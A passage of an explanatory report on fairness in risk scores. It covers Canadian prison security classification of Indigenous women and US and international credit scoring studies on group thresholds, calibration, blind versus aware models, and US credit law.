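Indigenous women are trying to bring a class action over the scale. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's decision in *Aileen Michel v. The Attorney General of Canada* (2025), the scale counts past convictions, the severity of the offence, age, alcohol and drug use, and "street stability", which covers work, education, family relationships and housing. The women argue that colonisation left Indigenous people worse off on many of these measures, so the scale gives them higher security ratings because of past mistreatment.

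The government accepts that Indigenous women as a group receive higher security classifications than other women in prison. It disputes that the scale overstates their risk, and its experts disagree with the women's. In 2023, a lower court refused to let the case proceed as a class action, without deciding who was right about the scale. In March 2025, the Federal Court of Appeal gave the women one more chance to rewrite their claim and apply again.

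Wardens can depart from the score when they classify a prisoner. Michel was at times held at a lower security level than her score indicated. The women also want to challenge cases in which officials raised an Indigenous woman's security level above the one her score indicated. If officials do this more often to Indigenous women, as the women claim, a perfectly calibrated scale would not remove the disparity.

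Since 2019, Parliament has required the prison service to consider the historical and social factors that affect Indigenous people, but the service may use them in a risk assessment only to lower the estimate. This can make the estimates less accurate. Suppose that Indigenous prisoners with a certain record have an average risk of 30%, and that considering their backgrounds would correctly put half of them at 35% and half at 25%. Under the one-way rule, the first half stay at 30% and the second half drop to 25%, so the average estimate falls to 27.5%, below the true rate of 30%.

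If the original estimates were too high, the rule could make them more accurate. Otherwise it is better understood as a decision that the state should not hold the effects of its own past conduct against a prisoner. Parliament could have pursued the same aim by leaving the estimates alone and raising the threshold for higher security. The women say that other tools the service uses to assess new prisoners break the rule, because they give higher risk ratings to prisoners who have suffered more from colonial oppression.

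In a recommendation for 2019–20, reproduced by Indigenous Watchdog, Canada's prison ombudsman, the Correctional Investigator, called on the Correctional Service of Canada to respond publicly to *Ewert* and to have outside experts test every risk tool it used on Indigenous prisoners. The Office of the Correctional Investigator's *2024-25 Departmental Results Report* still lists over-classification among its concerns. In October 2025, a quarter of a century after Ewert's first complaint, the service was still developing an Indigenous-informed way of setting security levels, according to the briefing notes in its *Appearance before the Senate Standing Committee on National Security* (2025).

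## Credit score cut-offs that differ by group

Canada's one-way rule changes the risk estimates for one group of prisoners. A lender could instead leave scores unchanged and use a different threshold for one group. Three American studies estimate how this would affect lenders' profits, access to credit and borrowers who default. A high American credit score usually means low risk, the opposite of COMPAS, so a lender refuses people who score below its threshold and approves more people if it lowers the threshold.

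### Five rules applied to the same scores

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to study FICO scores, which US lenders use widely. The scores ran from 300 to 850, and the data covered Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the next 18 to 24 months.

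Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for a loan at the best rates. At that score, 18% of people defaulted on at least one debt. Hardt and colleagues imagine a lender that breaks even at this level of risk. By the threshold formula, an approved borrower who defaults costs the lender about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as a refused applicant who would have repaid. They calculate the lender's profit under five rules for setting cut-offs.

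| Rule | What the lender does | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Sets each race's threshold at the score where 18% of that group default | 100% |
| Single threshold | Uses one threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Refuses the same share of would-be repayers in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Does the same, and also approves the same share of would-be defaulters in each group | 80.2% |
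| Equal selection | Approves the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Hardt and colleagues define equal opportunity as equal true positive rates, with repayment as the positive outcome. This report treats default as the positive outcome, so the same requirement becomes equal false positive rates. This is close to the requirement that Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested in Broward County.

Under the two most profitable rules, Black people who would have repaid found it much harder to get a loan than other people who would have repaid. Equal selection reversed this but lost 30% of the profit, because it doesn't take into account who repays. Equal opportunity lost 7% of the profit.

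Equalised odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default better for white people than for the other groups. Suppose that approving 80% of repayers means also approving 20% of defaulters among white applicants but 40% in another group. Under equalised odds, the lender can't use its better information about white applicants, so it must make mistakes about them at the same rate as about the other group. One threshold per group usually can't achieve this, so Hardt and colleagues gave each group two thresholds and used a lottery to decide on people who scored between them. This led to slightly more refusals of would-be repayers in every group, even though the rule is meant to protect them.

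Hardt and colleagues favour equal opportunity partly because of the incentives it creates. A lender that only maximises profit has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group, and it rejects the creditworthy applicants it can't identify. Under equal opportunity, poor predictions force the lender to approve more people in that group who will default, and the lender can reduce these losses by collecting better data.

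The profit figures are illustrative. The 18% figure is for default on any account, whereas the chance of default on a new loan at a score of 620 was about 2%. Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure because it made the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds easier to see.

Hardt and colleagues also warn that a gap in error rates does not show what caused it. They describe two imaginary scores. One combines an applicant's financial record with race, or with a proxy such as the languages spoken at home. The other uses only income, which in that scenario fully determines the chance of repayment. Only the first looks like racial profiling, but both can produce exactly the same pattern of race, score and repayment, so no test based on those three facts alone can tell them apart. They therefore treat a gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination.

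### When more lending lowers a group's scores

Hardt and colleagues say that equal opportunity moves the cost of poor predictions from applicants to the lender. But borrowers who default bear some of that cost. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how borrowers' credit scores change after they get a loan.

They assumed that repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If r is the chance of repayment, the average change is

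75r − 150(1 − r) = 225r − 150,

which is zero when r is two thirds. A loan therefore raises the borrower's score on average if the risk of default is below 33%.

If a lender loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, the threshold formula gives 1/(1 + 4), so it refuses anyone with a default risk above 20%. If it loses ten times as much, the limit falls to about 9%.

So at a ratio of 4, applicants with a risk between 20% and 33% would gain from a loan on average, but the lender would lose money on them. Above 33%, both the applicants and the lender would lose on average.

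An invented group of 1,000 people includes 300 with a 10% risk of default, 200 with a 25% risk and 500 with a 60% risk. The table shows how the group's average score changes as the lender approves more people, starting with the safest. People who are refused count as zero.

| People approved | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 300 | +15.75 |
| 500 | +19.5 |
| 700 | +7.5 |
| 825 | 0 |
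| 900 | −4.5 |

A lender with a ratio of 4 would approve the safest 300. A rule that makes it approve 500 helps the group. At 700 approvals the group still gains, but less than it would have without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 825 the gains and losses cancel out, and above that the rule lowers the group's average score, which they call active harm.

Both equal selection and equal opportunity can lead to any of these results. Suppose the invented group is a small minority and the lender approves 90% of a much larger group. Under equal selection, the lender would approve about 900 of the 1,000 people in the minority, because turning away good customers in the larger group would cost it more than accepting bad risks in the smaller one. The minority's average score would fall by 4.5 points.

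The effect of equal opportunity on the small group depends on the share of repayers the lender approves in the larger group. If that share is 70%, the lender has to approve about 535 people in the small group, and the group's average score rises by 17.4 points, slightly more than it would without the rule. If the share is 95%, the lender has to approve about 920, and the average falls by nearly 6 points.

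Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose a lender approves 40% of Group A and 60% of Group B. If Group A consists mostly of very safe and very risky people, the lender might be approving 90% of Group A's repayers but only 80% of Group B's. The most profitable way to close that gap could be to refuse more people in Group A. Equal selection never reduces approvals for the group with the lower approval rate. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither rule is always better for borrowers, but that equal opportunity is safer when the groups' scores have the same spread and differ only in that one group scores lower.

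Lending for profit alone never lowers a group's average score in this model. That result assumes that the ratio of the loss from a default to the gain from repayment is higher for the lender than for the borrower. The borrower's ratio is 150/75, or 2, so a lender with a ratio of 4 or 10 is always more cautious. A lender that recovers most of its money through fees or collateral could have a ratio below 2, and would then profit from lending to people whom the loan would harm on average.

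Liu and colleagues applied the model to the Black and white people in the data that Hardt and colleagues had used. At a ratio of 4, equal selection lowered the average score of Black people, while equal opportunity raised it about as much as lending for profit alone did. At a ratio of 10, neither fairness rule lowered it. A lender seeking only profit at that ratio refuses everyone with a default risk between 9% and 33%, so under a fairness rule it can lend to many more people before it reaches those whom a loan would harm.

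Fairness rules are also more likely to help a group if the lender underestimates its members' credit scores. The lender then approves too few of them under any rule, so extra approvals are more likely to go to people who will repay.

Regulators who care about borrowers' later scores could target those scores directly. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender choose the approval rate that raises a disadvantaged group's average score the most, within a limit on lost profit. In the invented group, the lender would approve 500 people if the lost profit stayed within that limit. This approach requires a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers, but so does predicting how the other rules would affect them.

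### What a credit score leaves out

The 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and they measure only changes in the credit score. The model gives no value to what a loan pays for, such as a car, a roof repair or a new business. It also assumes that refusing a loan has no effect on average.

Liu and colleagues explain how to add the effect of a refusal. Suppose being refused does as much harm as losing 50 points, perhaps because the applicant needed a car to get to work. A loan is then better than a refusal if 225r − 150 > −50, that is, when r is above 44%. The borrower's break-even risk of default rises from 33% to 56%. In the invented group, even a loan to someone with a 60% risk would then be only slightly worse than a refusal.

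The model has other omissions that could make lending look too attractive. It covers one round of loans, treats all loans as identical, and measures only a group's average score, which can rise even when the members who default suffer severe losses. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, a set of web pages accompanying the neighbourhood study below, notes that default can lead to aggressive debt collection and court action as well as a lower score.

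A lender could measure the effects of its loans, instead of assuming them, by comparing applicants just above its threshold with those just below it. These applicants are almost equally risky, but only those above the threshold got loans, so later differences in their finances would mostly reflect the loan. The lender would learn little about how loans affect people far below the threshold, whom a strong fairness rule might also require it to approve.

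### Lower thresholds for poorer neighbourhoods

*One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, by Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested separate thresholds by neighbourhood instead of race, comparing low- and moderate-income areas with all others. An area counts as low- or moderate-income if its median income is below 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area, or for the state if it lies outside one.

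They used a sample of American credit records from 2000 to 2021 to predict whether people who were up to date on their debts would fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years. About 14% of these people in the poorer areas fell that far behind, compared with 8% elsewhere.

One model used logistic regression and the other used XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. Neither model used a person's neighbourhood as an input. XGBoost predicted default better overall, but both models were less accurate for people in the poorer areas.

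For each model, Meursault and colleagues looked for the single threshold that earned a simulated lender the most, assuming that one default cancels the profit from four repaid loans. In the most recent data used to set thresholds, the XGBoost score would have approved 91% of people who would have repaid in richer areas and 85% in poorer ones, giving false positive rates of 9% and 15%.

To close the gap, they lowered the required score in the poorer areas until the lender approved about 91% of repayers there too. They left the required score in richer areas unchanged. Hardt and colleagues' method would have raised it slightly, which is a little more profitable but denies loans to some people who would otherwise get them.

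The results below are for people in poorer areas, on later data that the researchers had not used to set the thresholds.

| Share of people in poorer areas | Single threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 58.6% | 68.2% |
| Approved and would default | 2.3% | 4.1% |

For every 100 people in these areas, about ten more would get a loan and repay it, and about two more would get one and default. The share of people who default on a new loan would nearly double, so better access to loans would help some residents and harm others.

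Meursault and colleagues report that closing the gap when using XGBoost cost the lender about 0.6% of its simulated profit. But the table shows more than five extra repaid loans for each extra default, and the study assumes that a lender needs only four to break even, so the reported loss is hard to explain. The cost is probably small, but the 0.6% figure is doubtful.

The study also has to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it assumes that people would repay a new loan as they repaid their existing debts. This avoids the selective labels problem that researchers faced in Dane County, but a new loan adds to a person's debts and could itself cause them to default.

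### Does the gap show that the scores are worse?

The Philadelphia Fed's summary for general readers, *In Consumer Credit Markets, Can Fairness and Profits Rise Simultaneously*, wrongly says that separate thresholds ensure the same decision for people who are about equally likely to repay, wherever they live. In its own example, a lender lowers the minimum score from 700 to 650 in poorer areas only, so someone who scores 670 would get a loan in a poorer area but not in a richer one. If a score of 670 means the same risk in both places, the lender is treating equally risky people differently.

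Separate thresholds equalise the approval rate among people who will in fact repay, and nobody can identify those people in advance. According to the summary, a different threshold is necessary because the models are noisier in poorer areas. That noise probably contributes to the gap, since people with short credit histories are harder to assess. But default is also nearly twice as common in the poorer areas, and that difference alone can produce a gap under a single threshold, as in Broward County.

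Better data can reduce the part of the gap that comes from noise. If the rest comes from real differences in risk, the lender can in practice close it only by accepting riskier customers in one place than in another.

Neighbourhood is also a rough guide to need. A lower threshold for poor areas would help their well-paid residents but not poor people who live in rich areas. Meursault and colleagues suggest that lenders could also try thresholds based on an applicant's own income. They leave open whether fair-lending law would permit any of these schemes.

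### Can better models pay for fairness?

Meursault and colleagues propose that lenders introduce separate thresholds when they adopt a better model. They scaled simulated profits so that the highest, from XGBoost with one threshold, was 1,000. Logistic regression with one threshold earned just under 990 and left a gap of 7 percentage points between the neighbourhoods. XGBoost with separate thresholds earned just under 995 and closed the gap. A lender that made both changes would therefore earn more and treat the two kinds of neighbourhood more equally.

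But this lender would earn still more if it adopted only the better model. The fairness rule costs the same 0.6% either way, and the better model just makes the loss less noticeable. The proposal may still be politically useful, because a lender is less likely to resist a rule if its profits rise overall. It offers a lender that already uses such a model only the option of a partial change. Meursault and colleagues also tested moving the threshold one third or two thirds of the way, which gives up less profit but closes only part of the gap.

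In this study, better models improved predictions for both kinds of neighbourhood but did not reduce the disparity, according to the Philadelphia Fed's web pages. *Credit Scores*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports more hopeful results. It compared a machine-learning model with a widely used commercial score and found that the model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers, mainly because it handled poor-quality data better. The model also improved these borrowers' standing relative to others. The commercial score misclassified many people, especially those with low scores, so a lender that relies on such a score may have more to gain from a better model than the Philadelphia results suggest.

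Separate thresholds can increase profit. In Hardt and colleagues' data, the most profitable rule used a different threshold for each race because the risk at a given score varied by race. Purdue University's *Making AI Credit Decisions Fairer Without Sacrificing Performance* describes a similar method of setting thresholds by subgroup, and reports that even the version designed for performance reduced disparities by about 31%. The most profitable thresholds make credit easier to get for a disadvantaged group if the score overstates that group's risk, and harder if the score understates it.

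### The lender's losses and the borrower's

All three studies start from a threshold that reflects only the lender's costs, which vary by product. Meursault and colleagues say a lender may need six good accounts to cover one bad one in a typical credit card portfolio for low-risk customers, and about three in a portfolio for riskier customers. These ratios correspond to thresholds of 14% and 25%, so the same applicant could be too risky for one lender and acceptable to another.

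Lending errors harm lenders and borrowers differently. When a lender refuses somebody who would have repaid, it loses the profit on one loan, while the applicant loses the use of the money and the chance to build a better credit record. When it approves somebody who defaults, it loses much of what it lent, and the borrower may face debt collectors and years of difficulty getting credit. Like Philadelphia's probation department, a lender that sets its threshold by its own losses doesn't account for the other party's.

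Suppose a repaid loan is worth 500 to the lender and 1,000 to the borrower, and a default costs each of them 2,000.

| Whose costs count | Gain if repaid | Loss if not | Highest acceptable risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender only | 500 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Borrower only | 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| Both | 1,500 | 4,000 | 27% |

A hundred loans to people with a 25% risk would cost the lender 12,500 and benefit the borrowers by 25,000. The loans are worth making if both sides count equally, but a profit-seeking lender will refuse them. The lender could charge these borrowers more interest, which would make the loans profitable at a higher risk but reduce the borrowers' gain. Meursault and colleagues acknowledge that someone who gets a loan on much worse terms may be no better off.

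This argument supports a more generous threshold for everybody. It supports different thresholds for different groups only if the effects of refusal or default differ between them. A refusal may do more harm to someone with no savings and no relatives who can lend them money, and such people are more common in poor neighbourhoods. But a default may also do them more harm, for the same reasons. If both harms double for the borrower, the borrower's own break-even point stays at 33%, and the threshold that counts both borrower and lender moves only from 27% to 29%.

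## A US online lender that left out race and sex

Separate thresholds can make up for a score that misstates one group's risk. A lender could also correct the score itself by giving the model each applicant's race or sex. In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of this at a large US online lender whose model receives neither. Software approves or refuses every application and sets every interest rate, so differences between groups cannot be due to prejudiced loan officers.

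The lender supplied two sets of records. One covers 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019, with each borrower's monthly repayments and the return the lender was aiming for. The other covers 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including refusals and offers that applicants turned down. Both contain all the inputs the lender used to estimate risk. Lenders are not allowed to record race or sex for such loans, so the lender estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names. These estimates are probabilities, so a borrower with a 70% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black borrower in the averages.

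### Comparing profits instead of prices

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, wants a return of 8%, and recovers nothing from people who default. If it expects 5% of a group to default, it must charge about 13.7% interest. If it expects 10% to default, it must charge 20%. The riskier group pays more, but the lender earns 8% on both.

Now suppose the lender charges 20% but only 8% of the borrowers default. It earns 10.4%, so it overcharged them. If 12% default, it earns 5.6%, so it undercharged them. A lender that prices risk accurately should therefore earn similar returns across groups, and an unusually high return on one group suggests that the group paid too much.

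The profit test avoids weaknesses in other common tests. A difference in interest rates may reflect only a difference in risk. If auditors adjust for all the lender's inputs, a blind model will show equal prices for people with the same inputs, even if its risk estimates for one group are consistently wrong. Comparing default rates is subject to inframarginality, which the profit test largely avoids because the lender prices each loan according to the borrower's risk.

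Coots and colleagues measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which the repayments, discounted to the date of the loan, equal the amount lent. This measure accounts for when borrowers pay as well as how much.

| Borrowers | Lender's annual return | Average interest rate | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.3–8.8% | 19.4% | 10.7% |
| Hispanic | 8.3–8.8% | 20.3% | 12.4% |
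| Asian | 8.3–8.8% | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| Black | 7.7% | 20.2% | 13.4% |
| Women | 9.1% | 19.6% | 10.5% |
| Men | 8.3% | 19.7% | 11.8% |

By this test, the lender favoured Black borrowers and men. Black borrowers still paid more on average than white borrowers, but the difference was too small to cover their higher default rate. Men and women paid almost the same, although women defaulted less often.

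### Could something else explain the gaps?

Lenders often want a higher return on riskier loans, and this one did. Its records show that it lost a larger share of the money it lent to Black borrowers and to men, and that its target returns for both groups were among the highest. So it was not deliberately accepting a lower return from them because they were safer. Without any mispricing, their loans should have been slightly more profitable than the others.

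Black borrowers and men may also have shopped around more and accepted only the cheapest offers. Fewer than 15% of approved applicants in the second set of records took a loan, so their choices could matter a great deal. Coots and colleagues therefore estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for. In this estimate, loans to Black borrowers and men were still less profitable.

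This makes bargain-hunting an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out every effect of borrowers' choices. The estimates came from a model fitted to people who had taken loans. If Black applicants who accept an offer are riskier than those who decline, in ways the lender's data don't capture, the simulation would wrongly apply that extra risk to everyone.

### What the model got wrong

The remaining explanation is that the lender misjudged risk. It refused to share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own blind model on the 2019 loans, using the score's inputs. This model was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers but clearly understated Black borrowers' risk. It was also well calibrated for men but slightly overstated women's risk.

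They then looked for signs of the same errors in the lender's own decisions. The lender's interest rates should rise with its estimate of risk, so people who pay the same rate should default about equally often. But among borrowers who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

A blind model makes such errors when groups differ in risk even among people with the same inputs, as in the example of men and women with identical criminal records. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers may differ in whether relatives or friends can help with a payment in a bad month, which a credit file does not record. They could not establish whether this was the cause.

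### What adding race and sex would do

Coots and colleagues also trained an aware model, which received each borrower's estimated race and sex. It was hardly any better at telling defaulters from repayers, as measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the share of pairs of one defaulter and one repayer that a model ranks correctly. The AUC was 0.665 for the blind model and 0.667 for the aware model, a difference well within the margin of error.

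Yet the aware model was well calibrated for every group. Calibration can improve this much while the AUC barely changes, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a tenth of borrowers belong to one group, and the model raises all their scores by two percentage points. This doesn't change the order of any two people in the group, or of any two outside it. Only about 18% of pairs contain one person from the group and one from outside it, and in most of those the scores are too far apart for two points to reverse their order. A lender that judges models by AUC alone could therefore conclude that race and sex are irrelevant while it misprices loans to whole groups.

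| Estimated effect of the aware model | Approval rate | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | +1 point | Little change |
| Women | +1.5 points | Little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |

Among the applicants in the second set of records, these changes would lead to roughly 800 more approvals for women and 700 fewer for Black applicants. Matching the price of a loan to the borrower's true risk therefore helps one protected group and hurts another. For a Black woman, the use of race would offset at least some of the benefit from the use of sex.

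Anyone who defends blind models as a protection for disadvantaged groups must accept that this one overcharges women. An aware model would be more accurate, but it would also mean higher prices and more refusals for Black applicants. A lender could use sex and ignore race, but it would need a reason other than accuracy, such as a belief that Black borrowers should not pay more because of wealth differences that past discrimination helped create.

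Black borrowers whose risk the blind model understates gain from a lower interest rate if they would get a loan under either model. But those who get a loan only because the blind model understates their risk may be worse off if they default, as Liu, Dean and colleagues showed in their model of borrowers' later credit scores.

### How much the audit can establish

The lender's risk score is secret, so the evidence about its errors comes from a reconstruction of it and from the pattern of interest rates. The estimates of race and sex also contain mistakes that blur the differences between groups, so Coots and colleagues think the real racial gaps may be larger than those they found. The lender could not estimate race for about 15% of the borrowers or sex for 17%.

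The test covers only the pricing of approved loans, so a lender could turn away half its minority applicants at random, charge the rest a fair price, and pass. The 2019 loans ran for three years, and many were still outstanding when the pandemic began. If the pandemic affected the incomes of Black borrowers or men more than the lender could have foreseen, part of the gap in returns would be due to bad luck and not to errors in the lender's model.

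### Credit scores and later missed payments

Much larger studies have found similar errors in ordinary credit scores. For *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million Americans. They studied VantageScore 4.0, a widely used competitor of FICO. In 2020 the average score was 719 for white people and 621 for Black people.

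That gap is large, but it understates the difference in later missed payments. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on an account in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. The score also understated the risk for people from poor families. At 650, 54% of those whose parents were in the bottom fifth by income fell that far behind, compared with 43% of those whose parents were in the top fifth. Bakker and colleagues estimate that adding race to the score would widen the gap between Black and white people from about 100 points to 130.

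VantageScore's developer had reported that its score showed no such bias, but the developer did not know individuals' race and used the racial make-up of their postcodes instead. Bakker and colleagues got the same result with the developer's method and found that it came mainly from using postcodes. Most postcodes contain people of several races, so comparing postcodes can hide differences between racial groups.

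The racial gap in scores also remained among people with the same later payment record. The scores are therefore too favourable to Black people by the standard of calibration, but people who will keep up with their payments still get different scores depending on their race. Kleinberg and colleagues described this conflict between calibration and balance. Adding race to the score would improve calibration but worsen balance.

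These figures cover missed payments of any kind, most commonly phone, television and energy bills sent to debt collectors. They do not show how often each group would default on a new loan, but they suggest that the scores leave out more than income. Income and wealth together explained at most about a third of the differences in repayment between groups. Where people grew up mattered a good deal, even among adults with similar incomes.

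Evidence on women's credit scores is mixed. *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending* (Bennett, 2025) describes a study of subprime borrowers by Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang. Women's scores were 6 to 8 points lower than those of men with similar credit histories, yet women defaulted no more often than men with the same score. Bakker and colleagues found almost identical average scores for men and women in the general population. Both findings can be true, because equal average scores would still overstate women's risk if women repay more reliably.

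### Lenders outside the US that can use sex

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) used public data on more than 300,000 customers of Home Credit, an international lender, to simulate lending with and without information about sex. Women in the data were more reliable borrowers than otherwise similar men, but they were a minority and tended to have less work experience. A model without information about sex scored them largely on the behaviour of men with the same experience.

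According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an article by one of the researchers, excluding applicants' sex increased discrimination by a factor of nearly 2.8 and cut profit by about 0.25%. The study measured discrimination based on how often approved men and women repay, which can differ even under a single accurate threshold. Rejection rates are easier to interpret. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports that in one simulation, using sex reduced women's rejection rate by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged. Profit barely changed, so the affected women were probably few or close to the lender's threshold.

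Kelley and colleagues also tested ways to help women without giving the model an applicant's recorded sex. One was to train it on equal numbers of men and women. This lowers the model's estimates for women towards their true risk, but it also lowers the estimates for men, so the model understates men's risk even more.

Another method guessed each applicant's sex from the other inputs, with up to 91% accuracy. Guesses this accurate effectively give a lender a model that takes sex into account. Using them reduced discrimination by almost 70% and slightly increased profit.

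In Mexico, where lenders may consider an applicant's sex, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues trained separate models for male and female credit card applicants (*FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, 2024). The women's model approved 12.3% of the women whom a single model would have refused, and refused only 4% of those whom the single model would have approved. The default rate stayed at about 10%, and men's approvals hardly changed. As in the US audit, the effect was not visible in the AUC, which was 0.752 for the single model and 0.750 for the separate ones.

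### When a credit file contains too little

A score can be accurate for a group on average and still predict poorly for individuals in it. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that VantageScore 3.0, an earlier version of the score that Bakker and colleagues studied, was less informative about some groups of mortgage applicants. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. To include applicants who were refused a mortgage, Blattner and Nelson checked whether those applicants kept up payments on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards.

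The researchers considered two possible causes of the gap. The model might fit minority applicants badly because it left out race or was trained mostly on other people, or the credit files might contain too little information. They built new models with up to 219 inputs. Training a separate model for each group or giving minority applicants more weight barely narrowed the gap. Differences in the files explained about half of it. Minority and low-income applicants more often had short histories, few kinds of account or a past default.

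A short credit file can stay short, because someone who cannot get a loan cannot build a record of repaying one. Blattner and Nelson estimate that if scores were equally precise for every group, the gap in mortgage approval rates would shrink by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had wrongly refused.

### Noise and miscalibration call for different remedies

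Suppose a group of 100 applicants has 50 with a 5% risk of default and 50 with a 25% risk, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. The lender should approve the 50 with a 5% risk. Either of the two faulty scores in the table would lead it to refuse all 100.

| | True risk | Miscalibrated score | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 safer applicants | 5% | 11% | 15% |
| 50 riskier applicants | 25% | 31% | 15% |

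The miscalibrated score ranks everyone correctly but is 6 points too high. If the model includes group membership, it can subtract 6 points from the group's scores, and the lender will approve the right people. The noisy score already has the correct average for the group, so including group membership would not improve it. If the lender lowered the group's risk estimates or gave it a more lenient threshold, it would approve the 50 riskier applicants along with the safer ones. The lender needs information that distinguishes the riskier applicants from the safer ones.

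Blattner and Nelson found in simulations that noise alone could also produce the kind of miscalibration that researchers often take as a sign of bias. Suppose a test labels people "safe" or "risky" and is right 80% of the time in each of two groups. In one group, 80 of 100 people are safe. The test labels 68 people safe, and 4 of them (6%) are risky. In the other group, only 50 of 100 are safe. The test labels 50 people safe, and 10 of them (20%) are risky. A "safe" label is therefore less reliable in the second group, although the test makes errors at the same rate in both.

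Where this is the cause, adding race would repair calibration, but only by making the lender rely more on group averages. A safe person in the second group would be scored as riskier because of the other members' risk. Better information about individuals would reduce the miscalibration and let that person qualify on their own record. In the US audit, even the aware model put about a third of pairs in the wrong order, which shows how much noise can remain after calibration is repaired.

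Chioda and colleagues show that better information might come from delivery app records and details such as the type of phone an applicant has. They used these because none of their applicants had enough history for an ordinary credit score. The model's AUC was 0.707 among applicants who had placed at most two orders and 0.777 among those who had placed at least 27. However, more data will not necessarily raise a group's average score. Bakker and colleagues cite research on mortgage applicants in which adding account information would widen the gap between Black and white people's scores.

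## What US and EU law lets lenders do with sensitive attributes

The US online lender kept race and sex out of its model because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to score applicants by them. The Act, passed in 1974, at first covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of rights under consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the detailed rules, called Regulation B. For almost fifty years, Regulation B also restricted lenders' use of neutral inputs that harmed one group more than another. The CFPB removed that restriction in 2026, and plaintiffs in two lawsuits are trying to restore it.

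### Age as an input, and data on race

Age is the one protected characteristic that a credit score may include. The official commentary in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows this if the lender has derived the score from data, shown that it is statistically sound and revalidated it often enough to keep it sound. Applicants aged 62 or over, whom Regulation B treats as elderly, must receive at least as many points for their age as the most favoured younger group.

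Suppose a lender's data support 10 points for applicants under 30, 25 points for those aged 30 to 49 and 30 points for those aged 50 to 61. Applicants aged 62 and over must then get at least 30 points, even if they default as often as 40-year-olds, who get 25. So a lender can penalise applicants for being young, as the Public Safety Assessment does in bail cases, but not for being old. Accuracy doesn't explain why the law allows age and forbids sex, since the audit of the online lender found that leaving out sex made its risk estimates for women too high.

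Regulation B also generally stops lenders from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, because lenders must collect and report data on applicants' race, ethnicity and sex to help regulators detect discrimination. Congress ordered similar reporting for small-business loans in 2010, but the latest version of the CFPB's rule doesn't require lenders to comply until 1 January 2028. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, a lender that wants to check its results by race usually has to estimate applicants' race.

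The usual method of estimating an applicant's race combines surname and address. Suppose that everyone is Black or white, that 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the chance that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / 1.8, or 67%. This assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. Lenders have used such estimates to audit their models, but they are not allowed to use them to score applicants.

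### What the old rule led lenders to do

From 1977, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* reproduces the old commentary. A practice that fell more heavily on a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend it by showing a legitimate business need that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less unequal means. For example, a minimum income for an overdraft might exclude more women than men, but a lender could keep it if income predicted repayment.

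For a credit model, the last part of the test came to depend on whether another model predicts default about as well and refuses fewer Black applicants. If one does, the lender doesn't need the model it has. Many models are often about equally accurate, so lenders began to search for such alternatives before using a model.

A lender first trains a blind model and uses estimated race and sex to compare approval rates between groups. It then finds the inputs that contribute most to the gap and trains new versions that drop them, combine them differently or give them less weight. Some software does this automatically by penalising unequal results during training. The lender then tests the candidates on applicants whose records it did not use for training and picks one. The chosen model scores new applicants without using their race or sex.

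The results of an invented search might look like this, with the AUC again showing how well each model ranks applicants by risk.

| | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 0.720 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
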